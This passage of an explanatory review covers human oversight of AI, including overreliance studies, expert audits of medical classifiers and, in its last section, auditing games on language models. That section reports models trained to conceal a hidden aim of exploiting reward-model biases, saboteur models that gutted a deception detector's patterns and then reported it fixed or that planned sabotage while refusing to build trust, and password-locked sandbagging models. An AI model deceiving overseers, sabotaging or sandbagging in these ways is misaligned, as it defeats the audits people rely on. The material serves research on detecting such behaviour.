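*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI-written code. Suppose an AI changes how a program retries failed requests. It could write a paragraph explaining that the new version avoids overloading the server. A reviewer would learn more from the maximum number of attempts, a list of the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that runs the program through a failure and recovery on a simulated clock. The reviewer can then check whether the retries ever stop. The paragraph may still show which claims to test.

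Fok and Weld believe that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation can prove today that a patient will be alive in two years. This limit applies to single predictions, but a claim about a whole model is sometimes easier to verify, as shown by the test of whether a model relies on a hospital tag.

Overreliance is also harder to define when people cannot verify a prediction. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. A person who follows a model that is usually more accurate than they are will accept some wrong predictions, but the strategy may still be sensible. Most experiments measure overreliance only by outcome.

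Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* recommends Fok and Weld's approach for complex visual tasks and for answering questions. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also try to make people think before they agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait for the AI's advice or give their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these measures significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations.

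The measures had two drawbacks. Participants rated them less favourably, and tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. People who enjoy effortful thinking, described as having a high "need for cognition", benefited more. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers would. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

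In the apartment study's third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its errors just as well as those who didn't see it. The researchers think people noticed the odd apartments while making their own estimates.

Even a first answer may not be independent if the reader already knows the model. In a trial run of that experiment, participants gave their own estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen the two-input formula for earlier apartments made first estimates that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had absorbed the formula. A doctor who has used the same system for months might similarly absorb its patterns.

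There is little evidence on whether this remedy works for professionals. In the melanoma experiment, the clinicians made their own diagnoses first and still agreed with most of the wrong predictions. They would have made some of these mistakes anyway, and no group saw the predictions first, so we can't tell how much diagnosing first helped.

### Warnings about error

A warning takes less time than a forced delay. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. The AI that helped them made the same kind of mistake throughout. Participants classified 60 samples with its help and then 25 without it, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

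In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. Students told how often the AI was wrong agreed less with its wrong suggestions than those told how often it was right, and they were less likely to repeat its bias later. The two statements mean the same thing, so people who only calculated the expected benefit would have reacted identically. This suggests that checking also depends on whether the possibility of error comes to mind. However, earlier experiments by Kim and Song on a different task found no difference between the two wordings.

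In a second experiment with 198 participants, a general warning about errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The warning did not undo all the harm, because in the third experiment people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than a group that worked without AI. The task was easy to do alone, however, so a biased AI could hardly have improved anyone's accuracy.

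The red message in the apartment study was more specific, because it appeared only beside the unusual apartments and told people what was odd about them. A real system would need software to recognise unusual cases. Such a message would not help with errors on cases that look ordinary.

### Evidence and varied explanations

If people need something to check, a designer could show them the evidence behind a prediction, either alongside a written justification or instead of one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims to fact-check. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. Depending on their group, participants also saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or no reasons. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or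 do more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had the AI's written reasons, and returned to them mainly when those reasons seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its reasons, and more sceptical people the documents. So a fluent justification can make readers less likely to consult the material that would let them test it, especially if they already trust the system.

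All the groups had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents reduced overreliance. The documents were also unusually easy to reach. In an earlier study, people given links to outside sources opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. The first people to try the fact-checking task, who had no time limit, often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. Both observations fit the idea that people check when checking is easy.

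In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task. The thesis covers highlighted text, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning. But its experiment on how people use explanations is the same fact-checking study, in which each participant saw only one type, so it didn't measure whether several types together make people check more.

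Bansal and colleagues came closer to testing variety by showing some participants arguments for the AI's two most likely answers, either every time or only when its confidence was low. The second argument made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer.

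### Right predictions with wrong explanations

The discussion so far has covered wrong predictions. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, also studied wrong explanations of correct predictions. They asked 136 people with different levels of knowledge about birds to identify species from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a written description or a set of example images. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations.

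The incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. Measuring only the AI's accuracy would miss this effect. Suppose the AI correctly identifies a northern cardinal but describes its feathers as blue. A birdwatcher may notice the mistake and reject the correct answer, while a beginner may accept the answer and learn something false about cardinals. Spitzer and colleagues raise both dangers and propose a measure of how much incorrect explanations mislead people compared with correct ones.

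A strange explanation can mean two things to someone judging the whole model. The network may have reached the right answer for a bad reason, as the pneumonia networks did when they used the hospital as a cue, or the network may be sound and the explanation false. The latter can happen when a separate model writes the explanation, since that model can make its own mistakes. Someone who knows about birds can see that the description is wrong, but they have to test the network to find out which model is wrong.

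### Clinicians and laypeople in the same experiment

The evidence that easier checks, bonuses and requiring people to decide first reduce overreliance comes from people without professional expertise in the task. So does the evidence that a visible formula can make errors harder to notice. The warnings concerned an invented disease, so nobody could have expert knowledge of it. Professionals might check more because they have more at stake and know what to look for, or less because they are short of time. Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medicine.

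One remedy does have supporting evidence from professionals. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. The biased version of the model suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

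The table shows how the man's race or religion changed the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means it made no difference.

| | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias. The biased recommendations influenced both groups, and clinical training did not significantly reduce the effect. With flags, none of the differences was significant. The flag contained the same information as the recommendation but left the choice of action to the reader. (Neither came with an explanation, so the experiment is about how a system phrases its advice.)

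The gentler wording also weakened the effect of the unbiased model's advice. A recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, but a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For non-experts, the figure fell from 2.87 to 1.18 and was no longer statistically significant. So clinicians still paid some attention to the unbiased flags while ignoring the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, they might not have resisted a model that showed its bias less often.

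## Teams that combine domain experts and machine-learning specialists

Most of the clinicians in these experiments worked alone, with explanations someone else had chosen, and could not test their suspicions on the model. A mixed team can divide the work so that each group does what it is trained for. Machine-learning specialists produce the explanations, and domain experts identify what the explanations show and say whether a model should rely on it. The specialists then change the inputs to test whether the model does rely on it.

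In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) followed this sequence with five melanoma classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an early version of a product since approved in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the model that won a 2020 competition. Developers of several other models declined to share them. None of the five did well on 282 images from outside their training data, which gave the team a reason to investigate how the classifiers worked.

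### Making images that a dermatologist can read

Heatmaps work poorly for this task because the colours and patterns that dermatologists look for overlap or spread across the whole image. The specialists therefore made counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a picture that change the classifier's output. For each picture, a second network, the generator, produced one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant.

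Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for image *x*, and let *G*(*x*, *c*) be the generator's version of that image for a target output *c*. Training pushes the generator towards three conditions:

- *G*(*x*, *c*) looks like a real picture of skin.
- *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) ≈ *c*, so the classifier gives the intended answer.
- *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *f*(*x*)) ≈ *x*, so the generator can recover the original from the altered version.

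The last condition keeps both versions close to the original mole. An earlier form of the technique could also change details that had no effect on the classifier. A dermatologist can't tell such changes from meaningful ones, so the specialists altered the training to discourage them. They also had the dermatologists compare the two versions with each other rather than with the original, because any quirk of the generator would probably appear in both. The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections, and each took between a week and a month.

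### What the dermatologists saw

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, first threw out images with obvious artefacts. The team then used 192 images whose altered versions had passed the checks for all five classifiers, giving 960 pairs. The dermatologists judged the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it had classified as malignant. They said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. At about 30 minutes per 20 pairs, this comes to about 24 hours each.

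For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists typed whatever they noticed. The team then merged phrases with the same meaning, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could still add to. The dermatologists thus supplied the vocabulary, and the shared list let the machine-learning specialists count the answers. The team counted an attribute as pushing a classifier towards "malignant" if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

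| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Usually towards malignant | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the mole | Usually towards malignant | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | None known; probably lighting |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Towards benign in most magnified images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs | Doubtful; may indicate the part of the body |
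| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Disputed; may indicate sun damage |

The last row shows that a medical judgement can change. In 2023 the team found no literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use brown spots on the surrounding skin as a sign. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), which contains a later version of the study, makes an exception for them, citing newer research in which sun damage surrounded melanomas more often than harmless moles. A developer who had trained a classifier to ignore brown spots after the 2023 study might have removed a useful clue.

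DeGrave also reports that the two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but differed on how often it appeared. The audit can therefore support a claim that a classifier relies on hair, but not a precise ranking of hair against other attributes. Dermatologists with different training might also have noticed different things.

The dermatologists' impressions of which image looked malignant matched Scanoma's answers best, even though other classifiers were more accurate. An expert's approval of a model's apparent reasons therefore does not show that the model works well. On magnified images, the dermatologists agreed with ModelDerm less often than chance would predict, probably because its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

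### Testing the reading on the model

The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of a classifier's pairs. The tint often covered the whole image, which suggested lighting or camera settings, whereas inflamed skin would be red in particular places. The machine-learning specialists tested that idea by shifting the colours of 20,260 images by computer and running the classifiers again. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's answers more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as expected from the pairs. The largest average change for any colour shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

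This is good evidence of a flaw, and it took both kinds of knowledge to establish.

The team could not test most of the other attributes this way, because no available method could reliably add or remove something like an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. More worryingly, the surrounding skin was darker in some malignant versions, which could mean that the classifiers react to a patient's skin tone or only to dim lighting. The team tried to test this with experiments on brightness, but the results differed by method, so the question remains open.

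Finding the cause of a flaw can also require the training data. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that a classifier may use hair because of the particular melanoma images its developers happened to collect. An outside auditor often can't check this. The makers of the two apps had not published how they trained the apps, and some of ModelDerm's training images were never public.

Nobody had planted these flaws, so the audit could not measure what share of them the team found. The dermatologists could not report patterns they did not recognise, and the generators may rarely have changed some features, such as mole size. The team was also unusually well prepared to work together. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave was training as both a doctor and a computer scientist. Another member, Roxana Daneshjou, belonged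 to both a dermatology department and a data science department. Teams without such people may find it harder to work together.

### A panel that includes social scientists

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) relied on discussion instead of the blinded counts that DeGrave's team had used. Their tool, StylEx, also makes counterfactual images, but it changes one attribute at a time. They applied it to eight tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the front of the eye. Doctors don't normally attempt some of these tasks, such as estimating blood sugar from a picture of the eye. For each classifier, software searched several thousand adjustable properties of the image generator and kept about ten that had a strong, consistent effect on the prediction.

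*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the nine-member panel that interpreted the results. The panel consisted of a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a user-experience researcher, two social scientists with training in epidemiology, and four of the AI researchers. All nine worked for Google as employees or contractors.

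The clinicians and AI researchers first described each change in plain words. The social scientists and the user-experience researcher then read these notes, searched the literature in their own fields, and asked who was in the data and how staff had taken the images. The whole panel then classified each finding as known, known but in need of statistical checks, new, or probably confounded (a link produced by a third factor). If several explanations remained plausible, the panel recorded them all.

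One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, more often when StylEx added eyeliner. The machine-learning researchers had described the change only as "eye makeup". The ophthalmologist pointed out that women wear more makeup and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier might be using makeup as a sign of sex. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and eyeliner shifted that prediction too, which supports her reading. Other team members noticed that the change involved only black eyeliner, and asked whether the link would hold for other colours or for people with darker skin.

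In another case, medical experts relying on medical knowledge alone misjudged how a pale ring at the edge of the cornea affected the predicted chance of high blood sugar. They had not yet been told the direction of the effect. The ring is more common in older people, and they reasoned that diabetes tends to be worse controlled with age, so they expected a thicker ring to raise the predicted chance, but a thicker ring lowered it. Researchers who knew the data helped find a likely reason. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this. If the experts had known the direction from the start, they might have found a medical explanation to fit it, as many data scientists did with mislabelled plots.

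General knowledge also misled the panel about a classifier that predicted a patient's race from a chest X-ray. A higher collarbone made the classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher on bedside scans, which are taken from front to back. Because Black patients in the US have higher hospitalisation rates, the panel expected more bedside scans among them. But in this dataset, 68.9% of the images of Black patients were front-to-back scans, compared with 75.9% of those of White patients. That difference may explain the result, but the panel also considered curvature of the spine and did not reach a conclusion.

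Lang and colleagues conclude that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some of these associations. In their notes, people from different professions raised different explanations. However, the later reviewers had read the clinicians' notes, and nine people will usually produce more ideas than two, whatever their training. The researchers did not measure agreement between members. Most of the panel's explanations are still hypotheses, and Bennett and colleagues say each one needs further quantitative research and it is not yet clear how many will prove accurate.

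The panel did not have time to discuss every attribute, so one expert in each field chose which ones it would discuss, partly by whether the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. This screens out attributes that reflect faults in the generator, but it could also screen out those that look absurd because the classifier has learned something absurd.

### Where the handover fails

A finding can lose its meaning when one person passes it to another. According to the results section of Lang and colleagues' paper, overexposed, darker chest X-rays make a classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, but according to the abstract, underexposure has this effect. A radiologist asked to explain the finding would need to know which is right.

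Interviews by Hong and colleagues show how domain experts and machine-learning specialists communicate in companies, though mainly from the specialists' side, since most interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Some described a "curse of knowledge", finding it hard to tell what their colleagues didn't know. One who built models for hospitals learned that a list of the ten most important inputs did not help doctors, who wanted to see the five things they always check. Showing only those five makes an explanation easier to use, but doctors may never find out if the model relies on something else.

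Context also gets lost between technical colleagues. Before installing a model, one interviewee asked a data scientist to review all its settings and was told to reuse the previous ones. When something then went wrong, the interviewee could not tell whether the model or the system around it was at fault. Meetings with domain experts were hard to schedule, and nobody mentioned having software to collect experts' comments between meetings.

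One interviewee said that untested assumptions pile up because people are reluctant to object when everyone around them is rushing ahead with a model. Another, who worked in banking, had used explanations to win the trust of internal auditors and lawyers, which gave his team more freedom to choose models and reduced demands for monitoring. An explanation that wins trust in this way may lead to less checking.

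When a model and a domain expert disagree, the person who built the model often decides which of them is wrong. One consultant spoke of his clients' "superstition", meaning expectations that the data did not support. He may often have been right, but he was judging a question in the client's own field. Domain experts cannot easily object, because they usually depend on the builders to tell them how the model works. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their panel, and say that a panel needs a skilled facilitator to keep members from relying on status. The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how often they lead to a wrong judgment.

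### Letting the doctor change the model

A team can avoid a handover by letting the person who spots a flaw correct it. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors edit a generalized additive model (GAM) by redrawing the curve for each input. The tool does not work for ordinary neural networks.

Such edits matter when a model has learned a pattern that is true of its data but dangerous to act on. In one well-known case, models predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because hospitals treat these patients sooner. A data scientist who compared the models with the records would have found no error, but a hospital that used the models to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed care.

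A physician on the GAM Changer team used the tool to edit a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on records of 26,564 children. Three researchers joined by video call. The physician removed a peak in predicted risk at about 96°F because nothing in physiology would make 96°F more dangerous than 95°F. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate the risk to these children.

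The description of this session makes an error that can mislead a mixed team. It presents the curve as the risk of dying from sepsis, but the model had learned to predict which children received treatment for it. The dip may be accurate as a prediction of treatment but badly wrong as a measure of danger. Testing the edited model on the same records can't show whether the dip misrepresents the danger, because those records contain the same treatment decisions.

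GAM Changer guards against some handover problems. It shows how an edit affects different groups of patients, keeps a history in which users can record their reasons, and requires them to confirm every change before saving. Seven data scientists who tried it found it easy to use and said it suited their work. Their feedback suggests that the tool is convenient for data scientists, but does not show that doctors and data scientists make better corrections together.

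### The comparison that would settle it

Neither DeGrave's team nor Lang's compared a mixed team with domain experts and machine-learning specialists working separately on the same flawed models. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) included ophthalmologists and AI researchers in a user study, but analysed them as separate groups of graders rather than as a team.

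A direct test of mixed teams could use skin classifiers, some sound and some with planted flaws. Each pair of participants would consist of two dermatologists, two machine-learning specialists, or one of each. All pairs would get the same explanations, time and image-editing software. Some flaws should be obvious to anyone, such as reliance on a ruler in the picture, and others should take medical knowledge to recognise. Each pair would accept or reject every classifier and name the flaw in any it rejected.

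The groups being compared need to be the same size because a second reader can catch more flaws even without discussion. In an invented example, a dermatologist working alone rejects 40% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, while a machine-learning specialist rejects 30% and 20%. If their judgements are independent and one objection is enough to reject a model, together they will reject 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, of the flawed models and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, of the sound ones. A mixed pair that talks has to do better than this, for example by rejecting as many flawed models but fewer sound ones, before anyone can credit the discussion.

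Such an experiment would be expensive. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a hit rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 90 verdicts on flawed models in each group, and more if verdicts by the same pair tend to be similar. The experimenters could also add pairs made up of a researcher and an AI agent. Recording the discussions would be worth the extra effort because it would show how often one member noticed a flaw and the other talked them out of it.

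## Human auditors searching for planted behaviours in language models

Researchers have run experiments called auditing games, in which a "red team" trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and a "blue team" of auditors has to find it, or say which of several models has it. Language models are hard to audit because they can write almost anything, so an auditor can't list the possible flaws in advance as one might for an X-ray classifier.

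### What a known answer makes possible

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can count how often auditors miss it, as long as the auditors aren't told what it is. Almost all the work of an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, as Marks argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Once an auditor suspects, for example, that a model sabotages the training of its successor, testing that suspicion is fairly easy, as it was with the hospital tag.

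Keeping auditors blind to the planted behaviour also limits how much an auditing game can measure. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people who have learned the answer can't play again, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. Each game therefore yields only a few verdicts, and how the auditors reached them can be as informative as the score.

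### Four teams and one hidden aim

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked four human teams to investigate a model with a concealed aim. A red team had trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a tendency to give higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

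Anyone can notice the odd habits of a model like this, but it is difficult to work out that the film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote all have the same cause.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that several of the teams found the hidden aim, but that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without this access failed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

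Marks notes that many of the training documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so an auditor who finds one understands most of the problem immediately. An auditor of a real model may find nothing so explicit. The teams also had different access, so the result doesn't show whether the members of the losing team were less skilled. And because every team investigated the same flawed model, the game could not measure how often they would have reported a flaw in a sound one.

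### A public copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They tested several auditing techniques on the copy but did not repeat the game with human teams.

An automated system questioned the model directly in 100 conversations, but the model almost never revealed its aim, even when the system already had information about the biases. Direct questioning had worked in Mehta's experiment with hints, but those models had not been trained to conceal anything.

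Two other techniques are to have the model write the user's next message and to have it complete a third-person account of why an assistant is behaving strangely. With the original model, the first revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. With the copy, both rates were close to zero. An auditor who had learned from the original which techniques work could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusions about the copy, although both models had the same aim.

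A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising lead. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. It was active on the training documents about the biases too.

A blind auditor might still have misread this feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so its usual meaning gives little hint of a hidden aim. An auditor would have to notice what the passages where it was active had in common. The researchers already knew what to look for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a human team.

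### One auditor, five models and two hours

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI systems. A model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation of models less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would catch such a model if it did not try to hide.

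All five models in the game were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign. One of these had no further training, and the other was trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers trained the three saboteurs on examples of sabotage. One saboteur's examples showed the greatest possible damage, such as deleting files. The examples for the other two mostly showed subtle flaws, with an occasional obvious one. None of the three was trained to evade an audit.

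An AI agent called Petri tested the models first. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, summarised each transcript, and scored it for several kinds of bad behaviour. It also wrote an overall report on each model and calculated the model's average scores.

Sam Bowman, a researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified them all correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to harm the company at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

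### Why the averages looked normal

The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only the saboteur trained on extreme damage. The agent also produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two saboteurs, and it almost always recognised them when it summarised individual transcripts. But it left these findings out of its overall reports, and a few high scores had little effect on the averages. All five models, including the benign ones, often behaved erratically, which made the sabotage stand out less.

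A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If *k* out of *N* transcripts receive a high score *h* instead of the usual score *m*, the average rises by

*k*(*h* − *m*) / *N*

Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts of each model from 1 to 10, and a sound model averages 3. A sabotaging model behaves the same way except in ten transcripts, which score 9 instead of 3. Its average is higher by 10 × 6 / 2,000, or 0.03. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 2,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.045, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But someone who sorts the transcripts by score will find the ten examples near the top.

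Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading high-scoring transcripts himself. A score for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" was especially useful, although it does not measure sabotage directly. In one example, the model was asked to fix a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. It emptied the lists of patterns that the program searches for, so the program could no longer detect anything, and then reported that the problem was fixed. A reader needs to understand the code and know what the program is for to recognise this as sabotage.

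In another transcript, an employee pressed the model to release a second model without authorisation. The first model correctly refused, but its private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the idea that refusing might earn it more trust. A reader who saw only the answer would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

The auditor, Bowman, also had to judge whether bad behaviour was evidence of sabotage. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman could not confirm any further examples of clear sabotage by this model, so he kept his estimate of the probability that it was a saboteur below 50%. In a real audit, the researchers would have followed up on such warning signs.

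The benign models also misbehaved more often than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. An auditor who expected them to behave like the released model could have accused all five. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released one, an auditor could have identified every saboteur from the average scores alone.

Bowman missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. He had enough other evidence, but missing this might have mattered with a more careful saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove anything, so the auditor might have to compare the model's average performance on many tasks.

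The game shows that the agent available in January 2026 needed the human. But Bowman also relied on the agent, which created and ranked the transcripts he read, and nobody tested how he would have done without it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied the harder case of behaviour that can pass for an honest mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests. Sandbagging matters because governments and companies use such tests to decide how dangerous a model could be.

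The red team prepared five models named after trees. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on a hacking exercise. Both had a password that restored their performance, so the researchers could verify that the models had the abilities they appeared to lack.

The other three models were sound, but the red team had designed them to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model, altered to look larger. (Oak had the same quirks as Baobab, so the auditors couldn't treat a quirk as proof that a model was sound.)

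The five auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They were not allowed to compare the five models with one another, but they had one small model they knew to be sound. The table shows their estimates of how likely it was that each model was sandbagging.

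| Model | Right verdict | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they recommended Cedar, which was also sandbagging, as the only model fit for use. Their verdict on Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercise, which they suspected with 75% confidence, but they were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test, and it wasn't. In the second phase they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrongly changed their minds about Oak. They therefore caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, and wrongly flagged all three sound models in the first phase and two of them in the second.

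The percentages are a poor measure of how sure the auditors felt. To win, they had to assign at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each sound model, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated as a result. Exaggeration does not explain why the model they suspected least in the first phase was a sandbagger.

Auditors did better in an earlier trial game, where the sandbaggers were simpler and the sound models had no added quirks. In 40 person-hours, they caught one of the two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

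### Ten detection methods

The institute eventually tested ten methods. The researchers tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew the answers, so any success with these is weaker evidence.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and made sound models look suspicious |
| Prompts meant to raise performance | Did not separate sandbaggers from sound models |
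| Having the model write the user's messages | Sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves more often |
| Deception probes | Right about Cedar, no use for Oak, several false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the model* | Unreliable |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious features, but possible false alarms |
| Training on an example from the same test | Restored performance in both sandbaggers, but also raised it in some sound models |
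| Training on an example from another test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Did not help |

The deception probes were probably the most useful method in the first phase, but the auditors hardly relied on them. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To train one, the auditors told a model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest and recorded its activations in each case. They then checked whether its activations during the tests looked more like the dishonest ones.

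The auditors noticed that Cedar scored high on many tests and that no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, which raised the scores of Baobab and Oak. The auditors could see that these quirks had raised the scores, but they had no way to subtract the effect and check whether anything suspicious remained.

The result for Maple had a different cause. The auditors compared scores against a baseline from a small set of ordinary conversations. Maple's scores were higher, so the auditors became more suspicious. After the game, the researchers used a larger and more varied set, and the difference disappeared.

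False alarms like these weaken the evidence from a correct result. In general, the odds that a model is sandbagging after a positive result are

odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is sandbagging, and uses a probe that flags 80% of sandbagging models. If the probe also flags 10% of sound models, a positive result raises the probability to 84%. If it flags 60% of sound models, a positive result raises it only to 47%. The auditors in the AI Security Institute's game could not calculate these rates because they had only one model that they knew to be sound. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the institute's paper on the game, reports that the false positives undermined their confidence in the probes.

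To find out whether a probe worked, the auditors instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether its probe score rose as its performance fell. Oak's score did not rise, so they rightly ignored its probe. But the check didn't give them enough confidence to act on the correct result for Cedar. Taylor and colleagues think examining more closely which words set off the probes would have helped, though high justified confidence would still have been hard to reach.

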